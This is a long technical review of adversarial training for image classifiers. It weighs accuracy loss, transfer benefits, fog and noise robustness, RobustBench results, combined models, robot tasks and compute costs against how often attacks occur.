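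Salman and colleagues report that robust networks keep improving at transfer as they get wider, while standard ones stop. This would favour robust training as networks grow, but the network trained with a perturbation budget of 0.01, which is practically a standard network, also kept improving.

### Random changes and fog

Most organisations worry less about attackers than about dirty lenses, bad weather and faulty sensors. If robust training also protected a model against these, the reduction in everyday errors might justify the extra compute and the lower accuracy on clean inputs.

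*Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest case, random changes of limited size. It measures *probabilistic robustness*, the chance that a model still gives the right answer after such a change. If one random change in 10,000 would make a model misclassify an image, the model's probabilistic robustness on that image is 99.99%, although an attacker who found that change would succeed every time. The paper's benchmark, PRBench, covers 222 models trained by 13 methods on seven image datasets.

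In most cases, adversarial training protected models from random changes better than methods designed for that purpose, and it needed little or no more compute than those methods. An organisation that has already decided to defend against attackers therefore usually gets protection from random changes as well. Adversarial training is less attractive to an organisation that has no attackers, because the methods designed for random changes consistently gave higher clean accuracy. The compute comparison also does not cover standard training.

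The value of this protection depends on how often random changes occur. Suppose sensor noise affects 20% of a camera's pictures, and a robust model makes 5 more errors than a standard one on every 100 clean pictures. The robust model breaks even only if it makes 20 fewer errors on every 100 noisy pictures. Standard models are already fairly accurate under random noise too faint for a person to notice, so gains that large are likely only when the noise is strong.

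Some real disturbances other than random noise, such as fog, harm robust models more than standard ones. Croce and colleagues show this with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog at the heaviest of five levels. The table gives each model's accuracy on the foggy images and on clear ones.

| Model | Clear images | Heavy fog | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 74.4% | 20.4 |
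| Robust, from Engstrom and colleagues | 87.0% | 38.8% | 48.2 |
| Robust, from Carmon and colleagues | 89.7% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Robust, from Rice and colleagues | 85.3% | 22.0% | 63.3 |

With 1,000 images, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not gaps of 36 points or more. A likely reason for the gaps is that fog changes brightness gradually over large areas. Utrera and colleagues found that robust networks depend more on such broad patterns and less on fine texture. This helped the networks with blurred photographs, which lack fine texture, but fog distorts the broad patterns they depend on.

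Croce and colleagues add, without giving a figure, that adversarial training does help on average across all the kinds of damage in the same test collection, CIFAR-10-C. That average is of limited use to an organisation that knows where its cameras will be. A company that monitors a foggy harbour, for example, would do better with the standard model on both clear and foggy days.

Robust networks have a clearer advantage when textures change. Stylized ImageNet keeps the shapes of objects in ImageNet photographs but replaces their textures with those of paintings. Utrera and colleagues reported that, without retraining, a robust ResNet-50 classified 20.1% of these images correctly and a standard one 11.4%. After retraining on such images, the figures were 64.2% and 36.1%. These are large improvements, but few organisations classify photographs that look like paintings, and the robust network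 was about 18 points worse on ordinary photographs.

### Getting the same benefit for less

If the aim is a better representation, an organisation can choose the size of the perturbations used in training without considering attackers. Salman and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on images whose pixel values could each be changed by a limited amount, then transferred it to CIFAR-10 with its features fixed. The standard network reached 78.2% accuracy. Training with a limit of half a brightness level raised this to 90.6%, and a limit of 8 levels, the usual one in security research, raised it to 93.7%. The half-level limit gave four fifths of the benefit and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 2 points, compared with 21 for the 8-level limit.

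Using fewer attack steps reduces the computation, but a smaller budget does not by itself, because Salman and colleagues used three steps for every budget. Utrera and colleagues compared 20-step training with single-step training at the same budget and found that the 20-step version transferred only slightly better, although by the earlier count it takes 21 passes through the network for each weight update instead of two. Single-step training can leave a network open to stronger attacks, as Mądry and colleagues found, but this doesn't matter to someone who wants only the representation.

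Training with random noise takes even less computation because it needs no attack steps. When Utrera and colleagues added noise to the ImageNet images instead of adversarial changes, the network transferred better than a standard one, though clearly less well than the adversarially trained ones. Its ImageNet accuracy was 74.0%, only 2 points below the standard network's. Part of the benefit of adversarial training therefore comes simply from varying the training images.

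A larger standard network is another alternative. With full retraining, the standard ResNet-50 scored 73.4% on bird species and the best robust version 73.5%, while a standard network twice as wide scored 74.9%. The aircraft results were similar, at 85.6%, 85.7% and 86.6%. But on CIFAR-100, the robust version gained 2.2 points and the wider network only 0.5. For sharp images, widening the network seems a better use of extra computation than making it robust, although a wider network also takes more computation every time it runs.

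More data for the original training can help too. Salman and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kolesnikov and colleagues, in which networks trained on about 300 million roughly labelled images, 250 times as many as ImageNet has, transferred better to several tasks than networks trained on ImageNet. Developers can now start from models trained on even larger collections. The 2020 transfer experiments all started from models trained on ImageNet, so they don't show whether adversarial training would improve models trained on these larger collections. Utrera and colleagues found that the advantage of adversarially trained models shrank as they used more images of the new task, but this is little evidence of what would happen with more images in the original training.

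An organisation can find out which model suits its own task without settling these questions in general. Standard ImageNet networks are free to download, as are robust ones trained against perturbations of various sizes. A developer with a few hundred labelled images can retrain several of them, along with a larger modern model, and keep whichever makes the fewest mistakes on images set aside for testing.

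## How much accuracy is lost, and whether the loss can be avoided

The case against robust models depends heavily on their lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Researchers disagree about whether a robust model could ever match a standard one. Some think that for certain tasks no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Others attribute the gap to poor training methods, too little data or networks that are too small, all of which could improve.

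### A task on which no classifier can have both

To show that the loss can be unavoidable, Tsipras and colleagues invented a simple task for which they could prove it. A classifier has to guess a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 equally often, from one strong clue and *d* weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

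The strong clue is either +1 or −1, and it matches the label with probability *p*, for example 95%. Each weak clue is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred slightly above zero (at η) when the label is +1 and equally far below zero (at −η) when it is −1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak clue matches the label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A standard classifier therefore does better with the weak clues than with the strong one.

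An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06, twice η, can move the average of the weak clues from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that relies on that average is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The same attack reduces a strong clue of 1 to 0.94 at worst. Its sign doesn't change, so a classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

A cleverer classifier might combine the clues, but Tsipras and colleagues proved that this can't avoid the problem. If the attacker can change each number by at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

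$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When *p* is 95%, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The limit exists because attacked inputs look exactly like certain ordinary ones. In five of every 100 ordinary inputs, the strong clue is wrong and the weak clues point to the right label. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes only one error in 100, so it must follow the weak clues in at least four of those five cases. In the other 95 inputs, the strong clue is right. When an attacker reverses the weak clues in these inputs, they look the same as the first five, so the classifier follows the wrong clues at least four times in five. It can classify at most a fifth of the 95 correctly, which is 19.

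The proof covers every possible classifier and assumes unlimited data, so neither a larger network nor more examples would help. If all errors do equal harm, the weak clues are better when attacks make up less than about 5% of inputs, and the strong clue is better above that.

Photographs may not resemble this task. Tsipras and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in simple linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored them. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues also suggest that photographs contain many useful patterns that an attacker can reverse.

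People seem to be a counterexample to the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy, because they still recognise a dog when each pixel value changes by 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that current networks may depend on such patterns even if a perfect classifier exists.

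### Whether more data or larger networks would help

In a slightly different task, more data solves the problem. Suppose there are again 10,000 clues, each centred on +1 or −1 depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 4. The classifier has to learn from examples which clues rise and which fall when the label is +1. The attacker can change each clue by 0.5, which weakens the clues but does not reverse them.

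A classifier that has seen one labelled example can use it as a template and check whether a new input agrees with it overall. This works on almost every ordinary input, because slight agreement across thousands of features adds up. But the template is mostly noise, all of which an attacker can exploit, so the classifier fails on almost every attacked input. If it averages ten examples instead, much of the noise cancels out and it gets nearly all inputs right, attacked or not.

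Schmidt and colleagues (2018) used a model of this kind to show that learning to be robust can take more data than learning to be accurate. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that the extra data can be unlabelled in this model. This matters in practice because unlabelled photographs are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

The important difference between the two tasks is how strong the attack is relative to the clues. An attack of 0.06 can reverse a clue centred on 0.03, however much data the classifier has. An attack of 0.5 can't reverse a clue centred on 1, so a classifier with enough data can still use that clue. If photographs contain both kinds of pattern, more data should recover some of the lost accuracy but not all of it.

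Networks may also be too small. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof by Bubeck and Sellke about how many weights a network needs to fit *n* training examples of *d* numbers each. About *n* weights are enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly, without abrupt changes between one example and the next, takes at least *n* × *d*. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 154 million weights.

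Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved that when there is no limit on the classifier's complexity, the *decision boundary* of the best robust classifier stays close to that of the most accurate classifier. The decision boundary separates the inputs that get one label from those that get the other. The distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times the perturbation budget ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners.

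When each input is a single number, the most accurate boundary lies where the two labels are equally likely. Suppose that, near this point, one label becomes rarer three times as fast as the other becomes more common. The best robust boundary is then ε/2 away from that point. If the rates are equal, the boundaries are the same, and robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

This result is encouraging, but we can infer little from it about the number of errors, because a boundary that moves slightly through a crowded region can misclassify many inputs. The guarantee for finite data also requires at least about (1/ε)<sup>1.5*d*</sup> examples. That is a million examples for inputs of two numbers and a budget of 0.01, and a number with more than 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10 images and the usual budget. Photographs are far more regular than the theorem assumes, and much less data may therefore be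 enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to any classifier, not only to linear ones as Morris and colleagues describe it, so a more flexible classifier would not escape it. The two results are still compatible, because Morris and colleagues describe how the accuracy loss shrinks as the attack budget does. In the example with 10,000 weak clues, reducing the budget from 0.06 to 0.01 removes most of the conflict between accuracy and robustness, and the average of the weak clues indicates the correct class about 98% of the time even under attack.

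### What the best image classifiers lose

The theory doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost on real images, so the loss has to be measured. The RobustBench leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Three of its CIFAR-10 models show how much robust classifiers have improved at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

The oldest of them, from 2019, uses a training method called TRADES, which minimizes a sum of two terms:

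$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's list of probabilities for the possible labels. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, *D* measures how far an attack can change the network's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. A developer can increase β to make the network more robust, but this usually lowers clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained one of the other two models in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained the other in 2024.

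The table gives each robust model's break-even attack rate against three standard models, assuming that all errors are equally harmful, that there is no extra training cost, and that the standard models fail under every attack. The robust models' accuracies come from a May 2026 copy of the leaderboard.

| Robust model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even against 94.78% | Break-even against 96.0% | Break-even against 99.5% |
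|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 15.7% | 17.3% | 21.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.5% | 3.1% | 7.3% |

The baseline of 94.78% is the accuracy of the standard model that Croce and colleagues list on the leaderboard. Against that baseline, the break-even attack rate fell from about 16% to 1.5% in five years. At an attack rate of 1%, the 2024 model would be the better choice if a successful attack did 1.5 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

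This comparison understates how much accuracy the robust models lose. The standard model is an old network of modest size, trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. The robust models of 2023 and 2024 are much larger and were also trained on images produced by generative models. An organisation that has the resources to train such a model could use them to train a more accurate standard model instead.

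The other two baselines come from Bunzel. One is 96.0%, which a standard network of the same design as RobustBench's baseline reached in the paper that introduced the design. The other is 99.5%, the best result by any standard model on CIFAR-10. Compared with the best standard model, the 2024 network breaks even at an attack rate of 7.3%, the same rate as the robust model in Bunzel's example.

The ideal baseline would be the same network trained on the same images without attacks. Bunzel compared 90 of the 186 robust models in his study with standard models of exactly the same design and 94 others with standard models of a related design, but he did not match the training data. Among the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact design match at a perturbation limit of 8/255, the average accuracy loss was 7.9 percentage points and the smallest was 2.2.

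One of the smaller robust networks from 2023 can be compared with an exactly matching standard network, which has a clean accuracy of 96.0%. The robust network has a clean accuracy of 92.44% and a robust accuracy of 67.31%, so it loses 3.6 points of clean accuracy and its break-even rate is about 5%. The true loss and break-even rate are higher if generated images would also improve the standard network.

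In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained the same large network design with and without additional images. The additional images raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 60.86% to 69.15% and robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%. A shortage of data therefore explains a good part of the errors that robust models make. It is less clear how much of the accuracy gap between robust and standard models it explains, because a standard model might also have gained from the extra images.

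Bunzel reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model in his study, but the May 2026 RobustBench leaderboard lists it second, at 73.10%. RobustBench lowers a model's score when someone finds a stronger attack, which may explain the difference. The lower figure barely affects the choice between models, because it raises the break-even rate against the best standard model only from 7.3% to 7.5%.

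### Smaller budgets and harder tasks

Robust models lose less accuracy when the attacker is limited to smaller changes. RobustBench also tests models with a limit of 0.5 on the total size of a change, the kind of limit that Salman and colleagues used. For a CIFAR-10 image, this allows every pixel value to move by about two brightness levels, compared with eight under the usual limit. Compared with a standard network of the same or a similar design, models lose an average of 3.5 points of accuracy under the smaller limit and 7.6 points under the usual one.

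One robust model in this test was 0.4 points more accurate than its standard counterpart (95.74% against 95.34%). This is weak evidence that robust training itself raised accuracy, because the robust network was trained on extra images and the standard one was a smaller network that Bunzel used as a substitute.

The loss is much larger on tasks with more categories. The table compares robust networks with standard ones of the same design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The ImageNet test uses a budget of 4/255, half that of the other two tests.

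| Task and design | Standard, clean | Robust, clean | Robust accuracy | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.0% | 92.44% | 67.31% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 80.75% | 72.58% | 38.77% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 64.02% | 34.96% | 26.3% |

The same kind of network, trained by the same group, has to face more than three times as many attacks on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10 before its robustness makes up for the accuracy it loses on ordinary images. This is because it loses more accuracy on CIFAR-100 and resists fewer attacks there. Results from CIFAR-10 may therefore make robustness look more worthwhile than it would be for an organisation that has to distinguish hundreds of products or species.

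The ResNet-50 in the table dates from 2020, and newer ImageNet models do much better. The most robust one on the leaderboard, a large network called Swin-L, has 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy. It is more accurate than the only standard ImageNet model on the leaderboard, so a company that still uses an old ResNet-50 could gain both accuracy and robustness by switching to Swin-L, though it could also switch to a modern standard model.

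The standard ImageNet networks that Bunzel used for comparison have a median accuracy of 83.12%. The robust Swin-L is 4.5 points less accurate than a network at that median and breaks even with it at an attack rate of about 7%. It is 12.4 points less accurate than the best standard model, which has an accuracy of 91.0%, and breaks even with it at about 17%. The 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's study are on average 8.5 points less accurate than standard networks of the same design.

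### Training methods that promise a better balance

Many researchers try to reduce the loss without extra data, but the gains from new methods are often small. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off as still "hard to handle".

*Robust Alignment* tests one such method. Wang, Ye and colleagues looked at training images so close to a decision boundary that an attack of a tenth of the usual strength could push them across it. They found that weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly changed the network's robustness but could improve its clean accuracy. Their method therefore uses weaker attacks on such images, and it also trains the network to respond gradually to changes in the input.

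On a WideResNet-28-10 trained without extra data, the new method reached 87.54% clean accuracy and 51.76% robust accuracy, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for ordinary adversarial training. Against the 96.0% baseline, the new method lowers the break-even attack rate only from 14.3% to 14.0%. Extra images improved Gowal and colleagues' networks far more.

A more radical approach changes what the network has to learn. In adversarial training, a network must give an attacked image of a dog the same label as the original. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared four training methods in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, and on more than 80% of attacked test images the methods either all succeeded or all failed. They concluded that the failures come from the aim of the training, not from any one method. They therefore give every class a second, "dummy" class. The network may label an attacked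 image of a dog as "dummy dog", and a separate program changes this label back to "dog".

Defences that add dummy classes have higher reported clean and robust accuracy, but the usual tests may exaggerate the improvement. Given a picture of a dog, an ordinary attack tries to make any other class score higher than "dog". The easiest class to raise is often "dummy dog", so the attack stops there as if it had succeeded, although the defence's final answer is still "dog". *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) warns that standard attacks therefore severely overestimate the robustness of these defences. A real attacker would aim for a class other than "dog" or "dummy dog".

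Another option is to accept less robustness in return for a smaller loss of accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a training method that randomly varies the size of the attack from image to image and leaves some images unaltered. The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way on CIFAR-10, with two different proportions of unaltered images.

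| Perturbation budget in the test | Fewer unaltered images | More unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.19% | 94.56% |
| 1/255 | 88.98% | 88.49% |
| 2/255 | 82.62% | 82.32% |
| 4/255 | 69.40% | 68.87% |
| 8/255 | 48.27% | 46.63% |

With fewer unaltered images, the network is 1.8 points less accurate than the 96.0% baseline, and it breaks even with the baseline at an attack rate of 3.6% if attackers use the full budget of 8/255. The 2023 network of the same design resists more attacks but makes more errors on ordinary images, so it is the better choice only when the attack rate is above about 8%. Between 3.6% and about 8%, the less robust network does the least harm. A stronger attack than the one tested could lower its robust accuracy and narrow that range.

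### Combining a standard and a robust model

A developer can also keep a standard model and a robust one and combine their answers. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) present a way to do this that needs no further training of either network, so a developer can add it to existing models. They think few companies use robust models partly because lower clean accuracy makes them unattractive.

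Each network gives a probability for every class, and the combined model takes a weighted average:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{standard model's probability}+\alpha\times\text{robust model's probability}$$

The robust model's weight, α, must be above one half. Otherwise, an attacker who makes the standard model completely confident in a wrong answer can always override the robust model.

Suppose that α is 0.75 and someone attacks a photograph of a dog. The standard model now gives 100% to "cat", while the robust model gives 70% to "dog" and 20% to "cat". The combined score for "dog" is 0.75 × 0.70, or 0.525. The score for "cat" is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25, or 0.40, so the combined model still outputs "dog". In general, the combined model keeps the robust model's first choice if the robust model gives that class a lead of more than (1 − α)/α over every other class. In this example, the required lead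 is a third.

On another photograph of a dog, this time without an attack, the robust model might wrongly give 40% to "cat" and 35% to "dog". If the standard model is certain that it is a dog, the combined scores are about 0.51 for "dog" and 0.30 for "cat", which corrects the error.

The method works because robust models tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS increases this difference by adjusting the robust model's scores with a three-parameter formula. It also sets the standard model's confidence in its first choice to 100%. This gives the standard model more influence on the result for ordinary images, and it adds little to the damage an attack can do because a standard model under attack is often almost certain of its wrong answer anyway.

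The combined model is listed on RobustBench for three tasks. The table compares it with a leading single robust network on each.

| Task | Single network, clean | Single network, robust | MixedNUTS, clean | MixedNUTS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.62% | 59.68% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

The single network would make fewer errors than the combined model only if at least two thirds of all inputs were attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, or about 90% on CIFAR-100. The 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues does better on CIFAR-10, but it would still beat the combined model only if more than about 27% of inputs were attacks. For most organisations that want a robust image classifier, a combined model is therefore a better choice than a single robust network.

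It is harder to judge whether MixedNUTS is a better choice than a standard model. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.4 points above that of RobustBench's standard model, which would put the break-even attack rate at zero. But the standard half of MixedNUTS is a larger network than RobustBench's model and was pretrained on other large image datasets, so it may well be more accurate alone than MixedNUTS is. Compared with the best standard model on CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS is 4.3 points less accurate and breaks even at an attack rate of 5.8%. On ImageNet, it breaks even at about 14% against the best standard model and at about 2.7% against one that is 83.12% accurate.

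The combined model also has to run two networks for every input. Because the standard half always gives 100% to one class, small changes to the input usually leave its output unchanged. This can hide weaknesses from attacks that rely on gradients, as earlier defences did by accident. Bai and colleagues designed attacks that avoid this problem and used them alongside AutoAttack, which makes the robust accuracies more credible.

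*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second network by combining weights instead of answers. The method trains one copy of a network on ordinary images and another on attacked ones. It periodically averages the two copies' weights and restarts both from the average. The resulting network runs as fast as an ordinary one, but developers have to train it specially and can't assemble it from existing models.

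### Robots, and who bears the loss

Benchmarks count errors on individual images, but an organisation cares whether the whole system works. Lechner and colleagues tested whole-system performance on three robot tasks, using 456 models in total. They included larger networks and several newer training methods to see whether these had made adversarial training practical for robots.

In the first task, a network steered a simulated car using camera images. Each model made 200 test drives in the summer and winter conditions it was trained on, and 200 in new conditions, autumn and night. Most standard models completed all 200 summer and winter drives without leaving the road. No model trained with a large perturbation budget could drive safely. Errors may also build up, unlike on a benchmark, because a small steering mistake changes the next camera image.

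The second task was to recognise three hand gestures that switch a robot's operating mode. Lechner and colleagues took networks already trained on other images and retrained them on about 1,800 photographs of gestures. They measured clean accuracy on a new set of 459 photographs and robust accuracy on a different set, so robust accuracy can be higher than clean accuracy.

| Network | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
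|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small | None | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large | None | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large, with weight changes | 8/255 | 88.9% | 89.7% |

In the "weight changes" method, training makes damaging changes to both the images and the network's weights, so that the network learns to tolerate them. With this method, the largest network was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than its standard version. It was still 5.2 points less accurate than the best standard network, the much smaller ViT-Small.

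In the third task, a robot chose one of seven movements from the readings of a laser scanner. Lechner and colleagues used a certified method, which guarantees that the network never sends the robot forward when the scan shows an obstacle. Earlier trials suggested that the robot needs an accuracy of at least 80% to work acceptably. Standard networks reached up to 85.7%, but the best network with a guarantee reached only 78.7%, and those with the strictest guarantee scored about 53%. The break-even formula gives every lost point equal weight, but in this task losing a few points can make the robot unusable.

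Lechner and colleagues write in their summary that the lost accuracy outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". If improved robustness means robust accuracy gained, their gesture results don't support the claim, because the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 gained 75 points of robust accuracy and lost 25 points of clean accuracy. The claim makes more sense as a comparison they make elsewhere in the paper, between the accuracy lost to adversarial training and the few points that newer methods recover.

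If all errors are equally harmful, that ResNet-50 is a better choice than its standard version only when more than about 25% of inputs are attacked. For the robust ViT-Large, compared with the best standard network, the threshold is about 5.5%. Both figures are rough, because clean and robust accuracy were measured on different photographs and the attack was simpler than AutoAttack. The driving and laser results better support Lechner and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training was not yet ready for robots.

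The loss also occurs outside image and robotics tasks, but not in every task. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, language models that sorted messages usually kept or improved their accuracy during adversarial training. An organisation therefore can't assume that the loss on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet applies to its own task.

A small average loss can also be concentrated in a few classes or groups. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a loss of 1.1 points could mean 1.1 more errors per 100 images in every class or 11 more in a single class. If that class were a rare disease or one group of loan applicants, the robust model might be unacceptable despite the small average loss. In the driving task, adversarial training was particularly harmful in conditions missing from the training data, above all in autumn. A company that tested its car only in summer and winter would have underestimated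 the loss.

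## How much extra compute robust training needs

Raff and colleagues believe that robust training takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as standard training. At that level, many companies would be unable to afford it, whatever its benefits. Judging by the steps of adversarial training, however, the increase is much smaller when the network and the set of images stay the same.

### Counting the passes

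Standard training updates the weights after one forward pass, which produces the network's answers, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Training against a *k*-step PGD attack takes *k* + 1 of these pairs per update. By this count, training against the seven-step attack of Mądry and colleagues requires eight times as much compute as standard training, and training against a ten-step attack, now common for CIFAR-10, requires eleven times as much.

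The true figure is lower, because the passes in an attack take less computation. An ordinary backward pass computes two sets of gradients, one that carries the error back from layer to layer and one for the weights. Each takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so a standard update costs the equivalent of three forward passes. The attack leaves the weights alone and needs only the first set, so each of its steps costs two. Compared with standard training, the total is

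$$\frac{2k+3}{3}$$

| Attack used in training | Cost, counting pairs of passes | Cost, counting operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 step | 2 | 1.7 |
| 7 steps | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 steps | 11 | 7.7 |
| 40 steps | 41 | 27.7 |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations in their ten-step training program. Each update took as much compute as 27 forward passes, nine times as much as a standard update. This ratio is higher than 7.7 because they used the TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on the original and attacked images and so must process both.

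Measured increases in training time are slightly below the 7.7-fold increase given by the count. Gupta, Dube and Verma, in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a ten-step attack, using the same two graphics processors (GPUs) and 155 passes through the data. ResNet-50 took 1.1 hours with standard training and 6.8 hours with adversarial training, 6.2 times as long. The larger WideResNet-28-10 took 2.2 and 14.7 hours, 6.7 times as long. Loading images and other tasks take the same time in both kinds of training, which probably explains the lower ratios.

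### Where a multiple of 100 or 1,000 could come from

Raff and colleagues cite only Mądry and colleagues for their range, and that paper does not state how much more compute robust training needs. It uses seven attack steps for CIFAR-10, which implies at most 8 times the compute of standard training, and 40 for handwritten digits, which implies at most 41 times.

The network's size might account for the rest. Mądry and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider because robust training needs larger networks. Each layer connects all its inputs to all its outputs, so a network ten times wider has about 100 times as many weights and takes about 100 times as much computation. Training the wide network against a seven-step attack takes about 570 to 800 times as much computation as training the narrow one in the standard way. But the extra width also makes a standard network more accurate,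 and if an organisation would have chosen the wide network anyway, robust training adds only the computation for the attack steps.

Generated training images can push the multiple higher still. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues has 366 million weights and saw 500 million images during training, some of them more than once. They found that the compute for their method is very close to

$$7822\times N\times D$$

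arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of images processed. This gives about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations for the best model. The standard WideResNet-28-10 that Gupta and colleagues trained in 2.2 hours has about 37 million weights and processed 7.75 million images. The robust model therefore needed about 9 times as much compute for each weight and image, 10 times as many weights and 65 times as many images, which multiplies to roughly 5,700. On the same two GPUs, its training would take nearly a year and a half.

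This total excludes the compute used to generate the images. Each of the 300 million distinct images took 18 to 20 steps of a generative model. If each step took as much compute as one forward pass of the classifier, generation would increase the total by a little under half, although other developers can reuse the images. Development can also take more compute than the final training. Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10<sup>22</sup> operations across all their experiments, about seven times what their best model needed.

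Robust training could realistically take at least 1,000 times as much compute as standard training for an organisation that would otherwise use a small standard network and wants the most robust model available. For one that would train the same network on the same images either way, it takes 6 to 9 times as much. Retraining every quarter instead of once a year, which Raff and colleagues mention as an aggravating factor, quadruples the annual compute for both kinds of training, so the ratio stays the same.

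### "Free" training

Several methods reduce the compute needed for the attack steps. The best known uses one backward pass to produce the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, which is possible because the two calculations share most of their work (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) used the pixel gradients to strengthen the attack and the weight gradients to update the network at the same time. They repeated this several times on each batch of images, so the attack grew stronger over the repeats while the network learned from each one.

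To limit total compute, the developer makes fewer passes through the dataset. *SORA* (2026), for example, tests the method with eight repeats per batch and ten passes through the data. Each image takes part in 80 updates, which take about as much compute as 80 passes of standard training.

Shafahi and colleagues reported robustness comparable to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with almost the same compute as standard training. Their method was 7 to 30 times faster than other strong forms of adversarial training. It also made robust training on ImageNet practical for a small laboratory. With four GPUs, it took two days to train a model that classified 40% of images correctly under a PGD attack. The method is still in use, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

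Gupta and colleagues point out that a developer may have to run a compute-saving robust training method several times to find good settings, and that a bad setting drastically lowers clean accuracy. If finding good settings takes four runs, a sevenfold saving in compute shrinks to less than twofold.

### A single step, and the collapse it can cause

Training against a single large step takes only two pairs of passes per update, but Mądry and colleagues had found that it gave no protection against PGD at larger budgets. Wong and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Fast is better than free* with one change, starting the step from a random point within the budget. According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the step is 1.25 times the budget, so a budget of 8 gives a step of 10. If a red value of 120 starts at 117, the step takes it to 127.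 If it starts at 121, the step would take it to 131, so the projection brings it back to 128.

Wong and colleagues claimed that single-step training with a random start could be as effective as PGD training, but the claim fails for larger perturbation budgets. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion doubled the usual budget to 16/255 and found that this method gave a robust accuracy of 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. They also argued that the random start helps by making the average perturbation smaller, not by making the attacks more varied, because a single gradient predicts the effect of smaller perturbations more accurately.

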